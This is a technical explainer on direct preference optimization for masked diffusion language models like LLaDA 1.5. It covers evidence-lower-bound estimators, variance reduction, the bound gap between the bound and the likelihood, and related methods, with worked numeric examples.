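# Direct preference optimization for masked diffusion language models: evidence lower bounds and variance reduction

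## Masked diffusion language models, preference pairs and the missing likelihood

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* for models that write from left to right. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, so it requires computing both probabilities.

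A masked diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills in the masked tokens over several steps. The exact probability of a response is a sum over all the routes to the same text, which are too many to compute. Researchers therefore substitute a lower bound, which they can only estimate from random samples, and the noise in those estimates harms training.

*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed that noise and proposed Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO) to reduce it. The first preprint appeared on May 25, 2025, and a revision followed on October 12 with more theory, more experimental detail and small corrections to the figures. The conference version (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), contains experiments that the May 2025 preprint lacks.

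### Writing from left to right and filling in masks

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are autoregressive: they produce one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, the log-likelihood, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model $\pi$ gives the response, is

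$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(y^i \mid x, y^1, \dots, y^{i-1}).$$

The network outputs every term on the right anyway. When the response already exists, as in training, one pass through the network yields all $L$ terms. Their sum is exact and involves no randomness.

A masked diffusion language model learns from masked text. The forward process creates a masked copy of a response by replacing each token, independently of the others, with a mask symbol with probability $t$, where $t$ is a timestep between 0 and 1. The text is intact at $t = 0$ and fully masked at $t = 1$. With $t = 0.3$ and a ten-token response, the process masks three tokens on average, though a particular draw may mask one or six.

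The network, called the mask predictor, takes a masked copy and outputs a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every masked position at once. Training draws a random timestep, makes a masked copy and adjusts the network to give the true tokens a higher probability.

Masked prediction is older than these models. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with BERT, which also learns by filling in blanks but is unsuited to open-ended writing without substantial changes. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the masking ratio as the difference. A BERT-style model masks a fixed share of the tokens, while a diffusion model trains on every share from almost none to all, which makes its training loss a bound on the likelihood of the text.

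The sampler starts with the prompt and a fully masked response, whose length the user sets beforehand. At each step the mask predictor fills in all the masked positions, and the sampler keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again. In moving from timestep $t$ to an earlier timestep $s$, it remasks a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions on average. With four equal steps, it remasks about three quarters of the predictions after the first pass, two thirds after the second and half after the third. In principle the sampler chooses which tokens to remask at random, though in practice samplers often keep the model's most confident predictions.

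### LLaDA 8B Instruct

LLaDA 1.5 starts from LLaDA 8B Instruct, which Nie and colleagues built to test whether masked diffusion works at the scale of ordinary large language models. It is a Transformer with 8.02 billion parameters in which each position can draw on both earlier and later ones. Nie and colleagues pretrained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, which took 130,000 GPU hours, and then fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. During fine-tuning, the forward process masks only the response.

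They padded short responses with end-of-text tokens and treated the padding as part of the response, so that the model would learn when to stop. Because of this padding, the model produced far too many end-of-text tokens when the sampler always kept the most confident predictions, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, was 12.9%. Changing only the order of unmasking gave much higher accuracy with the same network. Random remasking reached 72.0%, and generating the response in blocks from left to right, choosing by confidence only within each block, reached 73.8%.

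Nie and colleagues did no reinforcement learning or other training on preferences, and they gave this as the reason the model fell slightly behind LLaMA3 8B Instruct, an autoregressive model of the same size. The lack of preference training makes the model a clean starting point for DPO. Zhu and colleagues used it as both the initial policy (the model being trained) and the reference (a frozen copy against which the loss compares the policy).

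LLaDA is no longer the strongest model of its kind. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a better 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA and describes the original as an initial attempt that trailed the autoregressive models Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

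A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how preferences arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

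$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance of winning.

Before DPO, developers worked in two stages. They first fitted a reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to find a policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

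The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an expectation, the probability-weighted average of a random quantity. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the expectation under the policy of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy would drift toward text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

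Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this problem has a solution on paper, and that the solution makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Taking logarithms in its definition and solving for the reward gives

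$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and to minimize the negative log-probability of the recorded preferences. For one pair, the DPO loss is

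$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\Big( \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big] \Big).$$

The loss takes four log-likelihoods: the policy's and the reference's for the chosen response, and the same two for the rejected one.

As an example with invented numbers, let $\beta = 0.2$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that after some updates the log-likelihood of the chosen response has risen from −50 to −48 and that of the rejected one has dropped from −40 to −41. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is now $0.2 \times 2 - 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$ and the loss is about 0.44. The loss has fallen even though the rejected response is still far more probable than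 the chosen one, because DPO counts only changes relative to the reference.

Each gradient step on the loss raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The weight is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found in their experiments that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The weight depends on all four log-likelihoods, so an error in any of them changes the size of the update as well as the reported loss.

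### Why the likelihood is missing

The derivation of DPO removes one intractable sum, $Z(x)$, but with a masked diffusion model each of the four remaining terms contains another.

A sampler that unmasks one token at a time in random order can produce the two-token response "good morning" in two ways. If "good" comes first, the mask predictor might give it probability 0.5 with both positions masked, then give "morning" probability 0.4 once "good" is visible, for a product of 0.20. If "morning" comes first, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.8, for a product of 0.24. Both orders produce the same text, so the probability of the response is the average of the two products, 0.22, whereas an autoregressive model uses only the first order.

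Under the rules of probability, the two products should be equal. For a perfect mask predictor they would be, and one order would be enough. But a real network makes each of these predictions separately, so the products can differ.

A response of $L$ tokens can be revealed one token at a time in $L!$ orders, which is about 3.6 million for ten tokens and more than $10^{500}$ for 256. The real count is higher because a sampler may also reveal several tokens in one step. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, write the likelihood as a sum over all these orders, and point out that each term needs its own series of passes through the network because each order presents the predictor with different visible tokens. The logarithm of this sum does not split into separate terms, unlike the logarithm of the autoregressive product, which becomes a sum of known terms.

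One can work with the average of the logarithms over random orders. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* that the training objective of a masked diffusion model is equivalent to this average. It is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average.

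A trained network defines a different distribution over text for each unmasking rule, as the GSM8K scores of LLaDA 8B Instruct suggest, so the likelihood depends on the rule, and for some rules it is tractable. Turok and colleagues showed that if the rule is deterministic, such as always revealing the position with the most confident prediction, a given text can be generated in only one order. Its likelihood under that rule can then be computed exactly by replaying the generation, revealing the true tokens in place of sampled ones, and adding up their log-probabilities.

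This works only if the visible text fully determines which position comes next. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FEROM*, describe LLaDA-style decoding in which the sampler draws a candidate token at every masked position and then reveals the one with the highest confidence. The order then depends on the draws, so the number of terms in the exact sum again grows combinatorially with the length of the text.

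Even with a deterministic rule, the exact computation takes as many passes as generating the response. If the preferred and rejected responses each have 256 tokens, revealed one at a time, the four log-likelihoods in DPO would take 1,024 passes, half of which would have to carry gradients for the policy. Turok and colleagues propose their method for evaluating models, which doesn't require repeating the computation at every training step.

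The remaining issue is sampling. A Monte Carlo estimate replaces an expectation with the average of a limited number of random draws, here of timesteps and masked copies. Its variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and its expectation, measures how far it tends to stray. This variance is considerable for masked diffusion models. When Nie and colleagues scored candidate answers on benchmarks, they needed more than 1,000 draws for stable results if each token was masked independently, and 128 if every draw masked an exact number of tokens. With 128 masked copies for each of four log-likelihoods, a single preference pair would take 512 passes through the model. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on 350,000 pairs and used eight copies per estimate.

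## Writing the DPO loss with evidence lower bounds

LLaDA 1.5 replaces each of the four log-likelihoods in the DPO loss with an ELBO. Each ELBO can be estimated from a few masked copies, with one pass through the network per copy.

### Two ways to estimate the ELBO

For a masked copy $\tilde y$ of a response $y$, let $M$ be the set of masked positions. Let $p_\pi(y^i \mid x, \tilde y)$ be the probability that the mask predictor of model $\pi$ gives the true token at position $i$. The first form of the ELBO draws a timestep $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$:

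$$B_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\Big[\frac{1}{t} \sum_{i \in M} \log p_\pi(y^i \mid x, \tilde y)\Big] \le \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The weight $1/t$ compensates for the visible tokens, which the sum leaves out. At $t = 0.25$, about a quarter of the tokens contribute, so the formula multiplies their total by four. LLaDA's training loss is the negative of this expression.

The second form draws a whole number $l$ uniformly from 1 to $L$ and masks exactly $l$ of the $L$ tokens, choosing the positions at random. (This $l$ has nothing to do with the subscript in $y_l$, the rejected response.) The weight becomes $L/l$:

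$$B_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{l}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}\Big[\frac{L}{l} \sum_{i \in M} \log p_\pi(y^i \mid x, \tilde y)\Big].$$

The two expressions are equal. In each of them, a particular set of $l$ masked positions contributes its sum of log-probabilities times a coefficient. In the first form the coefficient is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\, t^{l} (1-t)^{L-l}\, dt = \frac{(l-1)!\,(L-l)!}{L!}.$$

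In the second, it is $1/L$, the chance of drawing $l$, times the chance of drawing that set among all sets of size $l$, times $L/l$, and this product equals the same fraction.

The two estimators differ in how far a single draw can be from the average. Suppose a response has ten tokens and the network gives every masked token a log-probability of −1, regardless of which other tokens are visible. The ELBO is then −10. The fixed-count estimator returns −10 on every draw, because it multiplies the average log-probability of the masked tokens by the length. The random-rate estimator at $t = 0.3$ returns −3.3 if the draw masks one token and −20 if it masks six.

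Small timesteps make this worse. At $t = 0.01$, most draws from a short response mask nothing and give an estimate of zero, while the rare draw that masks a token multiplies its log-probability by 100. If timesteps can come arbitrarily close to zero, the variance of the random-rate estimator is infinite, because the squared values grow like $1/t^2$ while the chance of masking a token shrinks only like $t$. With a fixed count, the weight never exceeds $L$.

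Zhu and colleagues chose the fixed-count form for LLaDA 1.5 because masking exactly $l$ tokens gives more consistent samples, and because Nie and colleagues had needed far fewer draws with it when scoring benchmark answers. Later work on reinforcement learning for these models follows the same approach. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) presents the fixed count as the lower-variance variant of the same bound, and *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) divides by the number of tokens actually masked.

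A program that already masks at a random rate needs only a small change to compute the second estimator. When $t$ is uniform, the number of masked tokens $l$ is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $L$. Discarding the draws that mask nothing and replacing the weight $1/t$ with $L/l$ therefore gives exactly the fixed-count estimator.

### A response of two tokens

Suppose that for a response $(a, b)$ with both positions masked, the network gives $a$ a probability of 0.5 and $b$ a probability of 0.4. It gives $a$ a probability of 0.8 when $b$ is visible, and $b$ a probability of 0.5 when $a$ is visible. The fixed-count estimator then has three possible results.

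| Masked tokens | Probability of the draw | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1/2 | log 0.5 + log 0.4 = −1.609 |
| only $a$ | 1/4 | 2 × log 0.8 = −0.446 |
| only $b$ | 1/4 | 2 × log 0.5 = −1.386 |

The mean is −1.263. No single draw returns that number, and the least lucky one misses it by 0.82.

A sampler could reveal the text in two orders. Revealing $a$ first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.386. Revealing $b$ first gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, with a logarithm of −1.139. The average of the two logarithms is −1.263 again because, as the table shows, the fully masked copy supplies the first step of both orders and the copies with one masked token supply the second steps. The log-likelihood under random order is the logarithm of the average probability, log 0.285 = −1.255, so in this example the bound is just below it.

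The same argument works for any length. If we reveal $L$ tokens one at a time in random order, then when $l$ of them remain masked, every set of $l$ positions is equally likely, and so is every choice of the next token within the set. The expected log-probability of that step is therefore the average over the masked positions, which accounts for the factor $1/l$. An order has $L$ steps, and the estimator uses one chosen at random and multiplies by $L$. Ou and colleagues proved this equivalence. It also explains why estimates from a single masked copy are so rough, because one copy stands in for all the steps of all the orders.

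### The preference score, the loss and its gradient

The preference score is the quantity inside the sigmoid, with ELBOs in the place of log-likelihoods:

$$s_\theta = \beta\Big(\big[B_{\pi_\theta}(y_w \mid x) - B_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \big[B_{\pi_\theta}(y_l \mid x) - B_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

The loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(s_\theta)$. Training replaces each ELBO $B$ with an estimate $\hat B$, the average result over $n$ masked copies. This gives an estimated score $\hat s_\theta$ and an estimated loss $-\log \sigma(\hat s_\theta)$.

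For the gradient one needs the derivative of $\log \sigma(s)$, which is $\sigma(-s)$. The reference is frozen, so its two ELBOs have no gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log \sigma(s_\theta)\big] = -\beta\, \sigma(-s_\theta)\Big[\nabla_\theta B_{\pi_\theta}(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta B_{\pi_\theta}(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The ELBO is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so a DPO update amounts to a fine-tuning step on the chosen response minus a fine-tuning step on the rejected one, both scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-s_\theta)$. The reference model affects the update only through this factor.

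A masked copy trains only the predictions at its masked positions. If the two-token response is the chosen one and the draw masks only $b$, the estimated ELBO gradient is $2\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(b \mid a)$, so the update does not directly train the other three predictions. The random masks therefore affect both the direction and the size of the update.

The sign and the treatment of length both matter when implementing the formula. Many training programs store the cross-entropy, which is the negative of the ELBO, and *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* warns that plugging it in unchanged reverses the preference. That paper's method divides the difference between policy and reference by the number of response tokens. LLaDA 1.5 does not, following the original DPO, whose log-likelihoods are also sums over the whole response. Without this division, the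 same improvement per token changes the score more for a long response than for a short one.

### Diffusion-DPO for images

Wallace and colleagues faced the same obstacle with image generators in 2023. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over $T$ steps, so the probability of a finished image is an integral over all the sequences of noisy images that could lead to it. Most later work on preferences in diffusion models followed their method, Diffusion-DPO.

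They began by writing the DPO loss for whole chains, from pure noise to finished image. Given a finished image, one would then have to average over the chains by which the model could have produced it, and nobody can sample those directly. So they replaced them with chains from the forward process, which simply adds noise to the image. The score became

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{chains}}\Big[\log \frac{p_\theta(\text{chain}_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chain}_w)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(\text{chain}_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chain}_l)}\Big].$$

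This is the same as the ELBO-based preference score. A diffusion model's ELBO is the expected log-probability of the chain minus a term for the forward process. The forward-process term is identical for the policy and the reference, so it cancels in the difference. The same cancellation appears in the derivation in *Linear-DPO* (2026). The derivations in Diffusion-DPO and LLaDA 1.5 match up to this point.

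They part at the next step. The log-ratio of a chain is a sum over $T$ steps, or $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. Let $d$ be the score computed from one random step and one noisy version of each image, so that its expectation is the full score. The function $-\log \sigma$ is convex, meaning that it curves upward, and for such functions Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[d]\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(d)\big].$$

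Diffusion-DPO minimizes the right-hand side. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) restates the result in its practical form, where each one-step log-ratio becomes a difference of squared errors. The loss falls when the policy improves on the reference's noise prediction more for the preferred image than for the rejected one.

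Moving the average outside reduces the compute needed for training. The right-hand side is an average of complete losses, so a single random timestep gives an unbiased estimate of it and of its gradient. However, training then minimizes an upper bound on the loss written with ELBOs. That loss may itself be higher or lower than the DPO loss with exact likelihoods.

### The version by Borso and colleagues

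In *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) extended this derivation to discrete data such as text. They described the generating process as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which symbols jump from one state to another at certain rates, and wrote the score in terms of the rates of the policy and the reference. They then applied Jensen's inequality, as Wallace and colleagues had.

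For masking, the general formula becomes much simpler. Only masked positions can change, and two of the rate terms cancel because each network's probabilities add up to one. With time running as in LLaDA, from clean text at 0 to full masking at 1, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\, \tilde y_w,\, \tilde y_l}\bigg[-\log \sigma\bigg(\frac{\beta}{t}\Big[\sum_{i \in M_w} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w^i \mid \tilde y_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^i \mid \tilde y_w)} - \sum_{i \in M_l} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l^i \mid \tilde y_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^i \mid \tilde y_l)}\Big]\bigg)\bigg].$$

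In the original, time runs in the opposite direction, so the weight is $1/(1-t)$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the score from one masked copy of each response, computed with the random-rate estimator. The policy and reference use the same masked copy by construction. Borso and colleagues also worked out the case where the sampler can remask a revealed token, and found that only the weight changes.

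In a tiny test, they trained a model to write whole numbers as bit strings, with the number $i$ written as $i$ ones followed by zeros, so most bit strings are invalid. The preference pairs favored odd numbers over even ones. After fine-tuning, more than 90% of the valid samples encoded odd numbers. The share of valid samples fell at first, then recovered and rose above the reference model's.

The experiment shows that the loss can shift a model's preferences without ruining what it learned before. But the result offers little guidance for language models, where responses run to hundreds of tokens and the score sums over all of them. Borso and colleagues left language modeling for future work.

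### Keeping the average inside

The position of the average in the loss matters, as a made-up preference pair shows. Suppose a single draw, meaning one masked copy of each response, gives a score of 3 or −1 with equal probability. The full score is the mean of these two values, 1.

With the average inside, the loss is $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.31$. Every masked copy gets the same weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, because the weight depends on the pair as a whole. With the average outside, the loss is the mean of $-\log \sigma(3) = 0.05$ and $-\log \sigma(-1) = 1.31$, which is 0.68. The weights are 0.05 for the first kind of draw and 0.73 for the second, so training concentrates on the maskings under which the pair looks wrongly ranked.

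The outside version is low only if the policy favors the chosen response under nearly every masking, while the inside version requires this only on average across maskings. The inside version is closer to the original purpose of DPO, because the judge compared two complete responses and the Bradley-Terry model assigns rewards to complete responses, not to masked copies.

In practice, though, a program estimates the average inside the formula from a finite number of draws, and the expected loss depends on how many it uses. With one draw, computing $-\log \sigma(\hat s_\theta)$ gives an expected loss of 0.68 in the example, the same as with the average outside. Averaging two draws before the sigmoid gives 0.50, and averaging eight, the number LLaDA 1.5 uses, gives 0.36. The expected loss approaches 0.31 as the number of draws grows.

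The LLaDA 1.5 loss with a budget of one and shared masks is therefore nearly the same as the loss of Borso and colleagues, except that LLaDA 1.5 fixes the number of masked tokens and draws timesteps separately for the chosen and rejected responses. A single-draw estimate is unbiased if the target is the upper bound. Zhu and colleagues instead target the loss with the expectation inside the log-sigmoid, so they count the amount by which the upper bound exceeds it as bias, to be reduced along with the variance.

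Averaging inside also complicates the computation, because the weight $\sigma(-\hat s_\theta)$ then depends on all the draws. The program must either keep the intermediate results of every masked copy in memory until the score is complete, or compute the score first and then process the same copies again for the gradients. With the average outside, each draw is a separate loss, so the program can process the draws one at a time and add up the gradients.

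### The block-diffusion loss of LLaDA2.0

LLaDA2.0, from December 2025, generates text in blocks from left to right and fills in masks only within the current block. Bie and colleagues changed the ELBO to match. They split a response into $K$ blocks and predict the masked tokens of each block from the prompt, the clean text of the earlier blocks and the masked copy of the block itself:

$$B^{\mathrm{block}}_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\, \tilde y}\Big[\frac{-\alpha_t'}{1 - \alpha_t} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in M_k} \log p_\pi\big(y_k^i \mid x,\, y_{<k},\, \tilde y_k\big)\Big].$$

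Here $\alpha_t$ is the probability that a token is still visible at time $t$, and $\alpha_t'$ is its rate of change, which is negative. If $\alpha_t = 1 - t$, the weight is $1/t$, as in the first estimator above.

The formula applies to both masked diffusion and autoregressive language models, depending on the block length. It is the ELBO of LLaDA 1.5 when one block covers the whole response. When each block is a single token, each prediction uses exactly the text before it, and the bound becomes the exact autoregressive log-likelihood. With the 32-token blocks that Bie and colleagues used for generation, the average covers only orders in which each block is finished before the next begins. One pass through the network can still handle all the blocks, because the network receives the masked and clean responses side by side, and an attention mask limits each block to the text it may use.

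The rest of the loss has the same form as in LLaDA 1.5. Bie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and trained on 1.5 million preference pairs. Their printed equation for the ELBO lacks the minus sign in front of $\alpha_t'$, although it appears in the text where they first define the weight. Implemented as printed, the loss would train the model toward the rejected responses.

They trained a model with 100 billion parameters and estimated each ELBO from a single masked copy. Their formula takes the average inside the log-sigmoid, but with only one copy, training minimizes an upper bound on that loss, of the kind Diffusion-DPO uses.

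## Checking that the lower bound can replace the likelihood

Averaging over more masked copies brings an ELBO estimate closer to the exact ELBO. But the exact ELBO is usually lower than the log-likelihood, and averaging over more copies doesn't reduce that gap.

### The bound gap

The bound gap is the log-likelihood minus the ELBO:

$$G_\pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - B_\pi(y \mid x) \ge 0.$$

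The two-token response $(a, b)$ has a log-likelihood of −1.255 and an ELBO of −1.263, a gap of about 0.008. The gap exists because the text has different probabilities under the two unmasking orders, 0.25 and 0.32. In this example, the standard deviation of an ELBO estimate from one masked copy is 0.48, about sixty times the gap.

*DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the gap as a KL divergence between the masking process's distribution over routes to a text and the distribution over those routes that the model implies, given that it produced the text. In the example, masking gives each order probability 0.5. Given the text, the model would have revealed $a$ first with probability 0.25/0.57 = 0.44 and $b$ first with probability 0.56. The divergence between these two distributions is again 0.008.

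So the gap depends on how much the network's predictions vary across orders, not on how accurate they are. A network that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability predicts badly, but its gap is zero. If the variation is small, the gap is about half the variance of the log-probability across orders. For a long response, a standard deviation of 2 would give a gap of roughly 2.

### When the gaps cancel

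Let $m$ be the DPO score with exact log-likelihoods and $s_\theta$ the preference score with exact ELBOs. Writing each log-likelihood as an ELBO plus a gap gives

$$m - s_\theta = \beta\Big(\big[G_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - G_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y_w)\big] - \big[G_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) - G_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so the error is zero however large the gaps are. It stays zero as long as training changes the gap by the same amount for both responses.

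Suppose instead that $\beta = 0.2$ and that training widens the gap of the rejected response by 5 but leaves the other gaps unchanged. Then $s_\theta$ is too high by 1. A pair with an ELBO-based score of 1 has a true score of 0, so the policy has not learned the preference. Yet the weight on the pair's gradient has dropped from $0.5\beta$ to $0.27\beta$, which weakens its training signal too early.

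### The argument in LLaDA 1.5

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for trusting the substitution. The first is that the gap between the lower bound and the likelihood "can be small" in well-trained models. They cite work on diffusion models from 2015 and 2020, which predates large masked diffusion language models and mostly concerns images. They later call the bias negligible, which is a stronger claim than these citations support for an 8-billion-parameter language model.

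A small gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood at the start helps. The gap cannot be negative, so where it is zero it is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and the ELBO and the log-likelihood have the same gradient. Jiang and colleagues extend this to small gaps. They show that if the gap $G$ is a smooth function of the parameters, with smoothness constant $K$, the two gradients differ by at most $\sqrt{2KG}$. But this helps only while the gap remains small, and nothing in the DPO loss keeps it small.

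The second reason is the form of the loss, which Zhu and colleagues describe as symmetric and smooth. Because the loss is smooth, an error in the score changes it by no more than the size of the error. Symmetry is less reassuring because it cancels only errors that are alike for both responses, and training pushes the two responses in opposite directions. If the gap shrinks for the chosen response and widens for the rejected one, the errors add up and inflate $s_\theta$ relative to $m$.

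The error theorem doesn't show that the lower bound can replace the likelihood, because it measures the distance to the loss with exact ELBOs, not to the DPO loss with exact likelihoods. A check of how far the policy moved is more useful. On 128 examples with shared masks, the ELBO estimates of the final policy and the reference had a correlation of 0.9992. This makes a large change in the gaps between the ELBOs and the log-likelihoods less likely, but the evidence is indirect, because long responses have much lower ELBOs than short ones under any model, which by itself produces a high correlation.

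### Lowering a lower bound

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so raising it for the chosen response raises the minimum value that the log-likelihood can take. But lowering it for the rejected response may not lower the log-likelihood, because the gap between the two may widen instead.

Suppose that $(a, b)$ is the rejected response and that training changes the network's predictions as follows.

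| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $a$, both masked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of $b$, $a$ visible | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of $b$, both masked | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of $a$, $b$ visible | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.255 | −1.221 |
| ELBO | −1.263 | −1.806 |
| Bound gap | 0.008 | 0.585 |

The ELBO has fallen by 0.54, which the loss counts as progress, but the response has become slightly more likely.

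The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood is a greater risk for the rejected response than for the chosen one. Closing the gap can raise the chosen response's ELBO by at most 0.008 before the likelihood has to rise. But for the rejected response, if the probability of revealing the text with $a$ first goes to zero and the probability for the other order stays at 0.32, the ELBO falls without limit, while the likelihood only drops from 0.285 to 0.16.

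The gradients differ for the same reason. The log-likelihood gradient weights each order by its share of the total probability, which in the right-hand column is 8% for $a$ first and 92% for $b$ first. The ELBO gradient weights the two orders equally, so when training pushes down the rejected response, half of the weight goes to the order that now contributes only 8% of its probability.

This outcome isn't inevitable. If the four predicted probabilities had separate parameters, a small gradient step against the ELBO would lower all four and therefore the likelihood. The likelihood can rise only if some of the probabilities go up while others go down. That can happen in a real network because the same parameters are also used for every other response in the training data.

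### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Most experiments on this objection come from reinforcement learning. There the model samples several responses to a prompt, and training raises the log-likelihood of those with above-average rewards and lowers that of the rest. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, kept the ELBO for the good responses and replaced it with an upper bound for the bad ones. Pushing down an upper bound does lower a ceiling on the likelihood. Up to a constant, theirs is

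$$U_\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \mathbb{E}_{t,\, \tilde y}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\, \mathbf{1}[i \in M]\; p_\pi(y^i \mid x, \tilde y)^{\gamma}\Big], \qquad \gamma \ge 1,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i \in M]$ is 1 if position $i$ is masked and 0 otherwise.

The constant does not depend on the network, so it does not affect the gradient, but without it the formula need not be an upper bound. With $\gamma = 1$, the predictions in the left-hand column above give $U = -1.229$, which is higher than the log-likelihood, but those in the right-hand column give −1.407, well below the log-likelihood of −1.221. The constant vanishes if $\gamma$ is at least the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues chose $\gamma$ from 1, 1.5 and 2 for responses of hundreds of tokens, so without the constant their formula is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

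The logarithm outside the expectation also biases estimates from a few masked copies. Wang and colleagues therefore tried an equal mixture of the upper bound and the ELBO as well. They trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on four tasks, including Countdown, where the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. They varied only how they treated the bad responses. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three response lengths.

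| Treatment of bad responses | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO of bad responses worked much better than ignoring them, so it must have taught the model something about what to avoid. The mixture added between 1.0 and 7.6 points. Wang and colleagues picked checkpoints by test accuracy, so the smallest of these differences deserve little weight. On Sudoku, the run with the ELBO alone learned quickly but leveled off early, as one would expect if later updates mostly widened the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood.

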